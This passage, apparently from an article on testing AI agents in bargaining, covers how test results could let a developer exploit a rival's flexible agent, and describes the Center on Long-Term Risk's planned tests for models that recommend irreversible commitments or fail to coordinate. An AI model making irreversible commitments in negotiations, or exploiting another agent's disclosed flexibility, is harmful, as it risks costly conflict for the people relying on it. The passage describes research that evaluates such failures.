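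Testing could also make agents easier to exploit. In the announcement game, a company that learns its rival's agent is flexible can gain by making its own agent insist. Testers could reduce this risk by telling developers how often a pair of agents failed to coordinate and how much harm resulted, without revealing what the other agent was willing to accept.

Some current work covers parts of such a test. The Concordia contest used mixed-motive situations but only one language model, while Hayler and colleagues paired models from different developers, but only in common-interest games. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, plans to test how current models reason about commitments. According to DiGiovanni, the organisation will look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that fail to suggest a safe improvement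 when one is clearly advisable. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents. The organisation intends to share the results with AI companies' safety teams. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how well the findings will apply to future systems.
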